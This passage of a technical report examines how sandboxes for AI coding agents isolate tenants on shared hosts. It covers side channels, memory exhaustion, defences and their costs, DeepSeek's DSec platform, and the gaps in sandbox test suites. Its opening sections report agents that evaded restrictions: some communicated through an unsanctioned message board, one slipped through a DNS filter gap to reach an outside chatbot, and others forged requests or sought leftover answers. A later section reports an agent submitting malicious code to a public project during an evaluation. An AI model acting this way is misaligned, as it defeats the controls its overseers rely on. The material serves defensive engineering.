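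AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes only from AIR, which sells AI security. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the gap but couldn't rule it out.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their access keys outside, where a separate program on the host adds them to approved requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party add-on could send keys to an unapproved destination without asking the developer again. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. The flaw didn't let two sandboxes exchange messages, but it shows that a list of approved destinations protects data only if the service enforces it every time.

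None of these cases required breaking out of a microVM. The products isolated programs from the host's kernel and memory, but didn't fully control the services the programs could reach. So an operator can choose a strong sandbox engine and still leave programs an easy way out through those services.

Agents have already used such paths without being asked. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned shared message board rather than a timing channel. According to 机器之心, on 20 September another OpenAI agent was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog during an ordinary training task. When the restrictions blocked its search, it used a gap in the DNS filter to contact an outside chatbot.

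## Which defences close these gaps, and what do they cost?

Putting each tenant on its own host prevents nearly all the attacks in the previous sections, but it wastes a lot of capacity when tenants are small. Services therefore usually let tenants share hosts and rely on defences that waste less capacity. A shared host needs several of these at once because each stops only some of the attacks. For example, processor settings don't stop a tenant from filling the host's memory, and memory limits don't stop one from timing the cache.

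### A separate host for each tenant

A dedicated host runs sandboxes for one tenant at a time, so no other tenant can compete for its memory, fill its kernel tables or time its caches. Unlike a patch, this also protects against processor flaws that nobody has found yet.

The tenant's data still passes through storage, network and control systems that all customers share. Code injected into one of the tenant's sandboxes can still attack the others, and two of the tenant's agents can still exchange messages. The service must also clear the host's memory and disks before assigning the host to another customer.

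The cost of giving each tenant its own hosts depends mainly on how many sandboxes each tenant runs. Suppose a host holds 64 sandboxes and 1,000 tenants run five each. The 5,000 sandboxes would fit on 79 shared hosts. Giving each tenant its own host would take 1,000, almost 13 times as many, and each would be more than 90% empty. A tenant with 640 sandboxes fills ten hosts either way, so separating it from other tenants requires no extra machines.

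A cheaper option is to group tenants by how much the provider trusts them. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that each machine runs several copies of the Workers runtime, and that customers on the free plan never share a process with Enterprise customers. This helps protect Enterprise customers from attackers, because anyone can open a free account. Free customers still share processes with each other, and all customers on a machine share its caches.

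### Dedicated cores

An operator can instead reserve whole processor cores for each tenant. This stops tenants from reading each other's leftover data in a core's buffers or influencing each other's branch predictions. It doesn't protect memory, kernel tables or the last-level cache, which the Cloud Run attack used. It wouldn't stop L1TF Reloaded either, because that attack worked through the host's kernel.

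Operators also have to check what their software counts as a processor. Red Hat's *Best practices for avoiding noisy neighbor issues using cpu manager* notes that when simultaneous multithreading (SMT) is on, the container manager Kubernetes counts each thread of a core as one "CPU". A tenant with one reserved CPU could therefore share a core with another tenant. F5's *Simultaneous Multithreading (SMT)* recommends that systems that keep SMT on use a policy that allocates only whole cores.

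A coding agent would leave most of a reserved core idle. Giving every sandbox in one DeepSeek unit its own core would cut the unit's capacity from 380,000 sandboxes to about 30,000. The loss would be smaller if each tenant had many sandboxes that could share that tenant's cores.

### Core scheduling, or no multithreading at all

With core scheduling, the operator tags each tenant's programs. The kernel lets two programs use a core's threads at the same time only if their tags match, and leaves one thread idle if there is no matching program to run. Disabling SMT removes the second thread.

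Either setting stops attacks in which the attacker and victim run on the same core at the same time. A virtual machine doesn't provide this protection by itself. The gVisor project warns that an application in a normally functioning virtual machine can use the L1TF flaw against another one on the core's other thread.

Neither core scheduling nor disabling SMT stops attacks between tenants who take turns on a core, which is how Spectre-PHT leaked data between microVMs. Core scheduling also leaves a gap that disabling SMT closes. One thread can enter the host's kernel while a tenant's program is running on the core's other thread, so that program may be able to read some of the kernel's data.

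Disabling SMT can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, according to an estimate that Weissman and colleagues cite but did not measure. A service whose processors are always busy would then need up to 43% more hosts for the same work (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). But Zheng and colleagues found that hosts running coding agents tend to run out of memory before they run out of processing capacity. Such a host could disable SMT and still hold the same number of sandboxes, although demanding commands would take longer when several ran at once.

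Weissman and colleagues assume that most providers of short-running cloud programs keep SMT on unless the providers say otherwise, but report that Amazon's Lambda runs with it off.

The Flatcar project, which makes a version of Linux for running containers, advises disabling SMT on affected Intel processors if a physical host runs untrusted code outside a virtual machine, or runs untrusted virtual machines without some other protection. Linux can instead be set to disable SMT only on processors with a known flaw that requires it. This keeps more capacity, but the project notes that it doesn't protect against unknown flaws.

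### Dividing the cache and memory bandwidth

Many server processors can divide the last-level cache among groups of programs. A group can still read data from anywhere in the cache, but its new data can displace only what is in its own share. So an attacker can't fill the victim's share and watch for its own data to disappear, which is the basic method of the Cloud Run attack. A tenant that reads a lot of data also can't push out everything its neighbours have stored.

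The protection has gaps. If two sandboxes use the same physical page, such as a page from a common disk image, one may still be able to tell that the other has loaded it. Processors also keep a directory of what each core's own caches hold. If the cores share this directory and the processor doesn't divide it in the same way, an attacker may be able to time the directory instead.

Server caches can typically be divided into only about 10 to 20 portions, while DeepSeek has run 800 microVMs on one host. An operator could give a portion to each of a few large tenants, or separate trusted tenants from untrusted ones, but couldn't give every sandbox its own. The slowdown varies with the program. A script that needs little data may not slow down at all, while a program whose data no longer fits in its portion has to fetch from main memory much more often.

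Some processors can also delay a group's memory requests when the group uses too much bandwidth, which limits how much it can slow other groups. A strict limit wastes capacity in the same way as a reserved core, because the group can't use bandwidth that its neighbours leave idle.

Huang and colleagues chose not to limit memory bandwidth on DeepSeek's platform because they considered the remaining interference tolerable. They do use an Nvidia feature that splits each graphics processor (GPU) into isolated parts, and they give each benchmark its own part because benchmarks need accurate timing. Programs that don't need accurate timing can share a part, so more of them can run at once.

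### Restricting the clock

A timing attack depends on telling short operations from slightly longer ones, so a service can make it harder by giving programs an inaccurate clock. Adding random errors to the clock only slows the attack. If a cache miss makes an operation longer by an amount d, and each reading has a random error of typical size s, averaging n readings reduces the error to about s/√n. The attacker therefore needs roughly (s/d)² readings to shrink the error to d. If the clock's errors are ten times larger, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many readings.

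That can still provide a lot of protection. If the timing difference is 100 nanoseconds and each reading has an error of 1 millisecond, the attacker would need about 100 million readings to learn one bit. At one reading per millisecond, that takes almost 28 hours.

Cloudflare goes further by stopping the clock during calculations and forbidding multiple threads, because an attacker could use one thread as a clock for another. In an earlier account of its defences, Cloudflare argued that an attack lasting days was unlikely to succeed, partly because the company restarted every process at least once a week. It did not want to rely on this, so it also built the system that moves suspicious programs into separate processes.

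The attack on Workers got around this by increasing d. Schwarzl and Pedersen explain in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that a particular pattern of memory accesses turned one cached value into a long series of slow operations, which a remote clock could detect. Cloudflare's system for isolating suspicious programs acted only after a run had finished, so it could not stop a run that lasted for hours.

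Cloudflare has since added memory protection keys, which let the processor block a program from reading memory marked with another program's key. Intel and AMD processors have only 16 keys, so a process with thousands of tenants has to reuse them. If a runtime assigned 15 keys at random, any two tenants would have about a 7% chance of sharing a key. Schwarzl and Pedersen say the keys block the direct method their attack used but don't fully solve Spectre.

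The main drawback of a restricted clock is compatibility. Workers accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, though developers can convert many other languages to these. Cloudflare explains that a service running ordinary compiled programs can't forbid the instruction that removes data from the cache, and that disabling the precise clock would break many programs. A service that lets an agent install Linux packages therefore can't easily use this defence.

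Running each tenant in a separate process would be safer than relying on restrictions to the clock. Cloudflare says that on its system, where one core may switch between thousands of tenants every second, separate processes could easily take ten times as much processor time.

### Processor and kernel patches

Processor makers and kernel developers fix known flaws with new firmware and changes to the kernel. One fix, page-table isolation, hides most of the kernel's memory while an ordinary program runs, so the processor can't speculatively read it. Another clears a core's small buffers before an untrusted program starts. Others prevent a program's branch predictions from affecting the kernel or another program.

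These fixes can be incomplete. Weissman and colleagues describe an early update for some Skylake processors that cleared the buffers by filling them with old and possibly sensitive data, so the processors still leaked with SMT disabled. Some other processors didn't get the buffer-clearing update, so operators had to turn off TSX, a feature that lets a program make several memory changes as one unit. According to Flatcar, turning off TSX usually slows a machine less than disabling SMT.

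How much a patch slows a system depends on how often the processor has to do the extra work the patch requires. The fix for VMScape usually slows it only slightly, because the processor does that work only when control passes from a virtual machine to the program that manages it.

Patches don't stop attacks that exploit normal cache behaviour, and they can't fix unknown flaws. Newer processors avoid some old flaws, such as L1TF, so an operator could reserve its older machines for trusted work.

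### Keeping a tenant from exhausting the host

None of the processor defences prevents a host from running out of memory. Reserving every sandbox's full memory cap is the most reliable protection, but it gives up most of the benefit of overcommitment. Most operators will want to reserve less, while keeping enough memory free for the host's own programs and some simultaneous bursts.

A limit on each tenant's total use makes that spare memory much harder to exhaust deliberately. In the earlier example, a 64 GiB host ran 64 sandboxes that each normally used 0.5 GiB but could burst to 4 GiB. A tenant with ten sandboxes could exhaust the memory at will. Suppose the operator puts all ten in one control group with a limit of 12 GiB. The other 54 sandboxes normally use 27 GiB, which leaves 25 GiB for their bursts. The host then runs out of memory only if at least eight of them burst at once. If each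 bursts 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is about 0.5% at any moment.

The limit works less well if the attacker can open more accounts. With three accounts and ten sandboxes from each on the same host, the chance rises to about 9%. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting new accounts and spreading each customer's sandboxes over many hosts. A lower tenant limit would also help, but it would kill more legitimate work, as tight caps on individual sandboxes do.

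Limits also need to stop a tenant from gaining capacity by splitting its work. On DeepSeek's platform, an agent can create new projects and give each a share of its own project's quota. Huang and colleagues say a new project can't have more resources or permissions than its parent.

**Admission control** means checking for room before starting more work. DeepSeek's placement system picks a few suitable hosts at random and chooses the least loaded. This avoids sending a burst of new sandboxes to the host that looked emptiest a moment ago. The chosen host can still reject the sandbox if it is full. When DeepSeek's machines are more than 80% busy, the system sends some eligible new work to rented cloud servers. In one unit, 200 of these servers handle about 30% of the overflow at peak times.

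This check happens when a sandbox starts, but the sandbox's biggest burst of resource use may come much later. TideSand checks again before each demanding command, which gives better protection but requires the service to hold back the model's replies.

**Process and I/O limits** protect resources that a memory cap doesn't cover. They should also apply to programs that do work for a sandbox on the host, such as gVisor's file helper. Otherwise, a tenant can shift its work there. Recorded output needs its own size limit, which would have stopped the DeepSeek agent whose endless printing filled tens of gigabytes of storage. These limits may interrupt a few legitimate jobs, such as a program that produces a very large log, and they can't account for every lock and background thread in the host's kernel.

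If the host still runs out of memory, the operator can kill a sandbox or move it out of memory. Killing it frees memory quickly but may lose the agent's work. DeepSeek can instead pause a container and move its memory to disk, or save a snapshot of a microVM and shut it down. The sandbox resumes automatically at the next request. Huang and colleagues use this for agents whose training job has stopped, not as an emergency response to overload.

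Moving a sandbox may be too slow when memory use rises suddenly. Writing 4 GiB to a disk at 1 GB per second takes over four seconds, while Zheng and colleagues saw memory use change by as much as 2.9 GB in one second. An operator that plans to move sandboxes therefore still needs some spare memory, and it also has to protect the data it writes. Amazon recommends that Firecracker hosts either don't move memory to disk or do so securely.

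### How DeepSeek combines these defences

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, combines these methods at a large scale. Huang and colleagues say that one unit starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and can create more than 5,000 per second. DSec offers four types of sandbox, and the person or program requesting one chooses the type.

| Environment | Typical use | How DSec isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Short, independent scripts | A reused container inside a virtual machine |
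| Container | Software engineering and general tools | A container inside a virtual machine |
| MicroVM | Security tasks and computer use | Its own Firecracker virtual machine |
| Full virtual machine | Android and graphical programs | Its own larger virtual machine |

If an agent crashes the kernel under its container, only the containers in the same virtual machine stop. This could still affect a lot of work, because a virtual machine in Huang and colleagues' tests had 96 cores and 512 GB of memory. The researchers also keep different users apart to limit the damage from kernel faults and sudden bursts, so each host can hold fewer sandboxes.

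DSec marks a sandbox as failed if it loses contact with the program that manages it. Access rules also block agents from the platform's files and communication channels, even if the agents have administrative rights inside the sandbox. DeepSeek added these rules after agents tried to forge requests and find leftover answers. Huang and colleagues say that the rules don't provide a general defence against destructive actions such as triggering kernel bugs.

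DSec shares processor time by dividing sandboxes into those that need quick responses and those that can wait. Work that can wait runs at idle priority, so it gives way whenever an urgent task needs the same thread. In the earlier interference test with a chess program, idle priority alone improved response times by at most 3.4%. Core scheduling produced most of the improvement, and with it the program ran almost as fast at low background loads as it did alone. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining slowdown to lower processor speeds on a busy machine and to competition for the last-level cache and memory bandwidth.

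DSec's set-up improves speed but wouldn't be enough to keep competing customers' data apart. Its core scheduling groups programs by urgency, so two users' background programs can run on the same core at the same time. Its function calls also reuse containers after a clean-up that Huang and colleagues describe as best-effort, so one user's data could remain in the container for the next user.

DSec's memory savings come partly from sharing too. MicroVMs on a host can use one copy of the read-only system files and tools, which reduced peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. Sharing that copy might let one sandbox detect which files another has used. The risk is small when all the sandboxes belong to DeepSeek, but a public service would have to decide whether the savings justify it. Sharing also raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%, so it suits hosts that are short of memory better than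 hosts with busy processors.

DSec is good evidence that these defences can support a large amount of untrusted code at high density. But it serves one organisation, which chooses the work and can stop any project, so it is weak evidence of how the defences would perform in a service with competing customers.

### What providers tell operators to do

Amazon's advice for Firecracker also covers the machine it runs on. Weissman and colleagues list recommendations to disable SMT and the merging of identical memory pages, and to turn on page-table isolation and protections against L1TF and several types of Spectre. Amazon also recommends memory chips that resist RowHammer. The list Weissman and colleagues reviewed did not include buffer clearing.

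By default, Firecracker limits its own process to the minimum set of system calls it needs, according to its *Production Host Setup Recommendations*. This reduces the risk of an escape but doesn't stop sandboxes from competing for the host's resources or timing its caches.

gVisor relies on the host for protection against exhaustion and hardware attacks, and its policy for handling bugs reflects this. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* accepts reports of a sandbox crashing the host or a neighbour, but not of one using up the processor when the operator has set no limits. To get a public vulnerability number, a problem must also be specific to gVisor. A cache attack that works equally well between ordinary containers wouldn't qualify, so a short list of gVisor vulnerabilities says little about such attacks. gVisor's *Resource Model* adds that sandboxes may share host memory when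 they use the same file, and that side channels remain possible.

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes using gVisor and microVMs to protect the host's kernel from untrusted code. This aim is narrower than protecting tenants from each other's effects on speed and timing.

Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers product runs AI-written code in isolates. An example in Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* blocks internet access and gives the program only the functions it needs. This closes the easiest way to steal data. It also removes the outside clock that the attack on Workers used, unless one of the permitted functions can serve as a clock.

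Cloudflare acknowledges that isolates are harder to secure than virtual machines. According to VentureBeat, the company says security bugs are more common in V8, the JavaScript engine that runs the isolates, than in typical virtual-machine software. To compensate, Cloudflare installs V8's security patches within a day, puts a second sandbox around the whole process and isolates suspicious programs. Cloudflare also describes the design in its security documentation as "resistant to the entire range of Spectre-style attacks". The attack that Schwarzl and Pedersen describe shows that this claim is too strong, although Cloudflare has since improved its defences.

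### Which defences stop which attacks?

The table shows how well each defence protects one tenant from another on current hardware. "Leaks within a core" includes MDS, L1TF and Spectre attacks. None of these defences stops a program from sending data out directly over the network.

| Defence | Exhausting memory or kernel tables | Slowing memory access | Timing the last-level cache | Leaks within a core | Main cost |
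|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated host | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Almost 13 times as many hosts in the example with small tenants |
| Dedicated cores | No | No | No | Stops most | About 13 times fewer sandboxes at DeepSeek's density |
| Core scheduling by tenant | No | No | No | Stops those that need both threads, except some against the kernel | Some threads stay idle |
| SMT disabled | No | Slightly reduces | No | Stops those that need both threads | Up to 30% of processor capacity |
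| Divided cache and bandwidth | No | Reduces | Stops most | No | Less cache for each group, and only a few groups |
| Restricted clock | No | No | Slows | Slows | Can't run ordinary Linux programs |
| Processor and kernel patches | No | No | No | Stops known flaws | Usually small, but varies |
| Full memory reservation | Stops for memory, not for kernel tables | No | No | No | 3.8 to 10 times fewer tool calls than TideSand |
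| Tenant limits and admission control | Reduces | Slightly reduces | No | No | Some legitimate work has to wait or fails |

### A company running its own agents

Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents for its own engineers. Each agent normally uses 0.5 GiB of memory but can burst to 4 GiB, and each host has 64 GiB. If we ignore the memory the host needs, the company could choose any of these arrangements.

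| Hosts | Sandboxes per host | Sandboxes that can burst at once on each host |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 11, or 22% |
| 8 | 25 | 14, or 56% |
| 13 | 15 or 16 | All |

Four hosts should be enough if engineers start agents at different times. If the company runs all 200 agents together every night, eight would be safer, because many may run their tests at about the same time. The company could also start the agents in smaller groups.

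An operator whose main risks are accidents and injected code can reasonably leave SMT on and share most hosts. Tenant limits for each team, a separate kernel for each sandbox and a short list of permitted network destinations would reduce much of that risk. Agents that read unknown websites should run on different hosts from agents that hold important access tokens. Agents that must work independently, such as one that writes code and one that checks it, should also run on different hosts. Programs that measure their own speed need reserved cores or a machine with little other load.

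### A public service that accepts strangers' code

A public service has to assume that some customers are hostile. Suppose it has the 1,000 small tenants from the earlier example, whose sandboxes fit on 79 shared hosts. It could give each sandbox a microVM, use recent processors and install all the kernel and firmware fixes. It should also disable SMT or use core scheduling with a separate tag for each tenant. If memory limits the number of sandboxes per host, disabling SMT may not require more hosts.

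The service also needs memory limits for each tenant, checks before it starts new sandboxes, and tight restrictions on new accounts. It should share memory pages between tenants only if those pages come from approved public files. Keeping access tokens outside the sandbox gives an attacker less to steal.

Customers could still time each other's use of the last-level cache. That risk is probably small for most short-lived sandboxes, but the service could offer dedicated hosts to the few who need more protection. A customer whose program signs documents all day with a permanent key would have good reason to pay for one. If 20 of the 1,000 customers did, the service would need 97 hosts in total, 23% more than if everyone shared.

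## How are execution services tested, and what do the tests leave out?

Published sandbox tests mostly check what a program can reach from inside one sandbox, such as the host's files, the network or a risky kernel feature. They rarely include a second sandbox to see what happens to it. An operator could install all the defences a public service needs and pass every general test suite available without knowing how well its customers are protected from each other.

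Researchers have measured attacks between sandboxes, but each study covers a few attacks on particular machines. To find out whether a service is exposed to these attacks, an assessor has to run similar measurements on the service's own hardware, with its own settings.

### SandboxEval checks what code can reach

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests for systems that run untrusted code while evaluating AI models. Nineteen look for information about the system, its directories and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, eight try to contact external systems, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as shutting down the machine.

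Each test is a short Python program that tries one action. The result is "accessed" if the action works, "denied" if it fails, and "unknown" if the outcome isn't clear. Some of these actions could wreck a badly configured system, so Rabin and colleagues ran only the information-gathering tests in full. They checked whether the program had permission to change files but didn't make the changes. They replaced dangerous operations with harmless substitutes. For example, if a program could write random data to various directories, they took this as a sign that it might be able to fill the disk.

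The tests were tried on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI models. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor, blocks almost all network traffic and limits each job's resources and running time. The tests showed that code in the sandbox could read environment variables, the settings a system passes to its programs. Some contained keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the sandbox needed them.

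On Dyff, all the attempts to contact the outside world failed, as did all seven dangerous operations. On an ordinary research laptop, the same contact attempts succeeded, and so did the shutdown. The tests can therefore distinguish a carefully confined system from an unprotected one.

The tests show much less about resource exhaustion. Three of the 51 are relevant: one occupies the processor, one floods a website with requests, and one fills the disk. Dyff's result for all three was "denied", but this doesn't show that a host withstood an attempt to exhaust it. The processor test counted as denied because each container has a resource limit, although users can still run demanding calculations for long periods. The flood failed because Dyff blocks outgoing traffic. The disk result is harder to interpret, because programs could write to the temporary directory and Rabin and colleagues don't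 report how much.

None of the tests measures timing or the effect on another sandbox. A platform that reserves a whole host for each job could therefore get the same results as one that runs different customers' jobs on the same host and allocates them, in total, four times the host's memory.

### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared E2B, arrakis, microsandbox, gVisor and Daytona on a single physical server with 64 GiB of memory. They created every sandbox with the product's default settings. This makes the comparison fairer because no product could benefit from a newer processor or expert configuration.

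Three of the study's six measures rely mainly on tests of running sandboxes: how much of the host's kernel a sandbox can reach, what it reveals about the host, and which extra Linux protections are active or can be added. The other three use public records to measure published vulnerabilities, how quickly products adopt fixes, and how thoroughly developers test the engines with unusual inputs.

| Product | Host details leaked, in 28 probes | Finite process limit by default | Engine updates |
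|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0 | No | 399 days since the last update (self-hosted version) |
| arrakis | 1 | No | More than 471 days since the last update |
| microsandbox | 0 | No | Every one to three months |
| gVisor | 2 | Yes | Current |
| Daytona | 10 | No | Current |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't combine the measures into an overall score, because operators have different priorities. Daytona's default installation included every published fix for its engine from the two-year study period, but it exposed the most information about the host. Arrakis exposed much less, but its old engine lacked a fix for a serious flaw that could allow code to escape the sandbox.

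Each leak probe read a piece of information inside the sandbox and compared it with the host's. A match counted as a leak if it identified the host. The arrakis sandbox revealed the host's processor model, while gVisor revealed the host's total memory and machine model. Daytona revealed all three and seven other details, including the kernel version and the host's disk serial numbers.

Some of these details could help an attacker prepare, although none of them is another tenant's data. If the same disk serial number is visible in two sandboxes, they are almost certainly on the same host, so an attacker could use it to confirm co-location. The kernel and processor firmware versions help an attacker work out which protections against Spectre and similar attacks the host is missing. Daytona also revealed how many times each device had interrupted the processor. Those counts change with activity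 on the whole host, so a program might use them to tell when its neighbours are busy, although the study didn't test this.

The number of leaks can vary between runs. Daytona's list of disk partitions matched the host's in the final run but not in an earlier one, because the host still had a storage device attached from previous work at that time. All five products hid the host's recent load and uptime, information that could help an attacker detect neighbours or recognise a host.

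Only gVisor had a finite process limit by default. The limit was 76,946 and came from the settings of Docker and the host's service manager. A program that used 1 MB for each process would need about 75 GiB to reach it, more than the server's total memory. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted any finite limit as a pass because they wanted to know whether the product works with one, not whether the number is low enough to protect the host.

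The missing process limit matters most for Daytona, whose containers share the host's supply of process IDs. Operators can set quotas for processor time, memory and storage in Daytona, but they would have to change its source code to add a process limit. In the three microVM products, a limit on the host wouldn't apply to processes inside the guest anyway.

The study didn't launch a fork bomb or try to exhaust any other resource. Its list of extra protections doesn't include memory, processor or disk limits, and the study didn't check whether the listed protections stop attacks. Flaws that could stop the host or another sandbox from working came up only in the review of published vulnerabilities described earlier.

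The study also leaves out processor side channels and attacks between tenants. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call it Part 1 of 2, and Part 2 doesn't appear to have come out yet. They plan to examine seven aspects of the products' configuration, including network controls and the handling of secrets, but none is specifically about attacks between tenants. They also suggest testing whether a storage device attached in one sandbox can become visible in another.

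### Guidance and scoring schemes

In August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released sandboxing guidance and software for people who evaluate AI agents. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three add-ons for Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. One uses Docker containers for simple set-ups, one uses Kubernetes for larger ones, and one uses full virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect controls the evaluation from outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model has requested, so it isn't directly exposed to the model's code.

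An accompanying protocol helps teams decide how much isolation they need based on which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the model can reach over the network. AISI says its main current concern is agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, but it also runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape.

AISI's guidance is for choosing a sandbox, and following it doesn't show how well the sandbox works. None of its three categories specifically covers sharing a host with other tenants, although an agent that exhausted the host's memory would arguably have compromised the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use these categories to define their threat model.

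The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, includes resource limits. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the CEO of the software vendor Coder, the taxonomy divides a sandbox's protection into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network access, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The resource layer covers whether an agent can exhaust processor time, memory, disk space or running time.

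Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

| Score | How the sandbox enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | It doesn't |
| 1 | The program is supposed to cooperate but can ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces it, and an operator could change the settings |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

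A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely an operator can adjust the layer. According to the scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, most sandboxes cover two or three layers well and ignore the rest. The taxonomy therefore recommends combining products and taking the highest score for each layer.

The strength scale works better for access than for shared resources. A sandbox with no network device deserves a high score because a program can't use a device that isn't there. But every program needs some memory, and a strictly enforced memory cap doesn't protect other programs on the host if the caps add up to more memory than the host has. The score measures how hard it is to get around a limit, but not what happens when every program uses its full allowance.

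The taxonomy's developers have scored 26 products, but TechRadar reports that they inferred nearly all of the scores from documentation. They also supply a program that users can run in a sandbox to check the claims. Coder's CEO had only public accounts to work from when he tried to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and he mostly couldn't. The accounts described the network boundary in some detail but didn't mention resource limits.

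### Which attacks do the tests cover?

The table includes two benchmarks discussed earlier. CIRCLE asks models to write programs that use a lot of resources, and SandboxEscapeBench tests whether models can escape from containers. "Measured" means that someone ran a relevant test, even a limited one. "On paper" means a review of documents or published vulnerabilities.

| Test or scoring scheme | Direct exhaustion | Harm to neighbours | Processor side channels | Shared-memory leaks | Covert channels |
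|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEval | Measured, using harmless substitutes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Five-product comparison | Process limits measured, vulnerabilities on paper | On paper | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agent Sandbox Taxonomy | Mostly on paper | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CIRCLE | Measured | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SandboxEscapeBench | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

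The gaps partly reflect what these tests are for. SandboxEval, for example, is for researchers who want to run generated code without damaging their own systems. It doesn't measure cache timing, which is a reasonable omission for that purpose. But a good result on any of these tests isn't evidence that a provider's tenants can't harm each other.

A test of one sandbox is much easier to share than a test of how sandboxes on the same host affect each other. Anyone can run SandboxEval's Python programs from an ordinary account. To test whether one sandbox can slow down another, the assessor needs both on the same host, which a customer usually can't arrange or confirm. Processor attacks also need adjusting for each type of processor, so a program that works on one host may find nothing on another that is just as exposed.

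Providers' security audits and penetration tests could fill some of these gaps, depending on what the testers did. A tester with one account can look for escapes but can't show whether one customer can harm another. A customer reading an audit report should look for tests that used at least two accounts on the same host, and check whether the testers measured timing or only looked for ways to reach files. Confirming that the provider sets resource limits is useful, but it doesn't show whether those limits work.

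Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, can reveal attacks between tenants, as Google's reward for L1TF Reloaded shows. But some attacks may fall outside the rules. gVisor's reporting policy, for example, excludes some kinds of resource exhaustion. A researcher would have little reason to spend months on an excluded attack, so a lack of reports about it would be little evidence that a service is safe from it.

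### What a sound assessment would record

Finding a limit in a configuration file doesn't show that it works. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* says to "Exercise the rule, not its presence", and calls for exhaustion tests as well as evidence that the limits are in effect. Google Cloud advises customers to set resource limits on every sandboxed container so that a faulty or malicious program can't exhaust the machine's resources. To test those limits, an assessor would run a demanding program and check whether a neighbouring sandbox still gets enough resources.

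The result depends heavily on the conditions, so a report needs to describe them.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tenancy | Two customers may share a process, a kernel, a host or only a storage system, and each kind of sharing allows different attacks |
| Placement | An attack from a different host will fail even if the service has no defences |
| Hardware and patches | Processor model, firmware, kernel version and multithreading settings determine which leaks are possible |
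| Neighbour's slowdown | Response times before, during and after heavy load show whether the limits protect other work |
| Channel capacity and error rate | Together they show how long a secret would take to leak |
| Behaviour on failure | An overloaded host may stop the attacker, stop the victim or leave programs running without a monitor |

Outsiders often can't get all of this information. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could see which engine version the self-hosted form of E2B uses, but not which version E2B runs on its own cloud service. Providers could give such details to an independent assessor and publish only the conclusions.

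Assessors should report a covert channel's error rate as well as its speed, because the faster of two channels may carry less information. Under the capacity formula given earlier, a channel that sends 2,000 signals per second with 20% errors carries about 556 bits per second. The channel in the earlier example sends half as many signals but carries 714 bits per second because its error rate is only 5%.

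The number of attacking sandboxes also affects the result. When Xiao and colleagues tested their disk attack on a large Alibaba server, they needed at least two sandboxes to slow the neighbour. An assessor who tried only one would have reported no problem. A realistic test should use as many sandboxes as one customer could get onto a host, and then try several accounts.

To test how the host fails, the assessor should increase the load until something stops and record what stops first. The limits have mostly worked if the kernel kills the program that caused the shortage, but not if it kills another tenant's sandbox. The assessor should also check whether monitors and network filters still work under load, and how long the host takes to recover. For example, microVMs that don't return freed memory could leave the host short of memory long after the attacker's program has finished.

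Assessors should run these tests on isolated hosts that they control and nobody else is using. An exhaustion test on a shared service could interrupt other users' work, and a side-channel test could expose their data. Agents can also do things the assessor didn't plan. During one evaluation, AISI found that an agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project. AISI's monitoring had detected data leaving the test system, and the team stopped all related evaluations.

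An isolated host also has less background cache activity than a busy one, which can distort the results. To reduce this difference without involving real customers, the provider can set aside a host with its usual hardware and settings and fill it with test programs that imitate ordinary customer workloads.

### A worked test of a neighbour's slowdown

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether one tenant can slow another on such a host. One sandbox acts as the victim and runs a small program that answers simple requests. Other sandboxes keep the host about as busy as usual. The assessor sends the victim 1,000 requests and records how long each takes.

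The assessor then uses a second account to start several sandboxes that take up as much processor time, memory and disk access as their caps allow, and sends the victim another 1,000 requests. The attacking account stays within its limits because the test checks whether those limits protect the victim.

The assessor decides what counts as a pass before the test starts. In this example, the median response time may rise by at most 10%. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, may rise to at most 1.5 times its original value. At most one request in 1,000 may fail.

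| Measure | Before load | During load | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median response time | 200 ms | 214 ms | 7% longer | Pass |
| 99th percentile | 260 ms | 910 ms | 3.5 times as long | Fail |
| Failed requests | 0 | 3 | 3 more | Fail |

These figures are invented, but they show how a service could fail the test even though a typical request hardly slows down. The slowest requests matter because an agent makes many tool calls in one task. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being among the slowest, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 40% chance of hitting at least one slow call. A long delay could cause a timeout or lead the agent to blame its own program for the delay.

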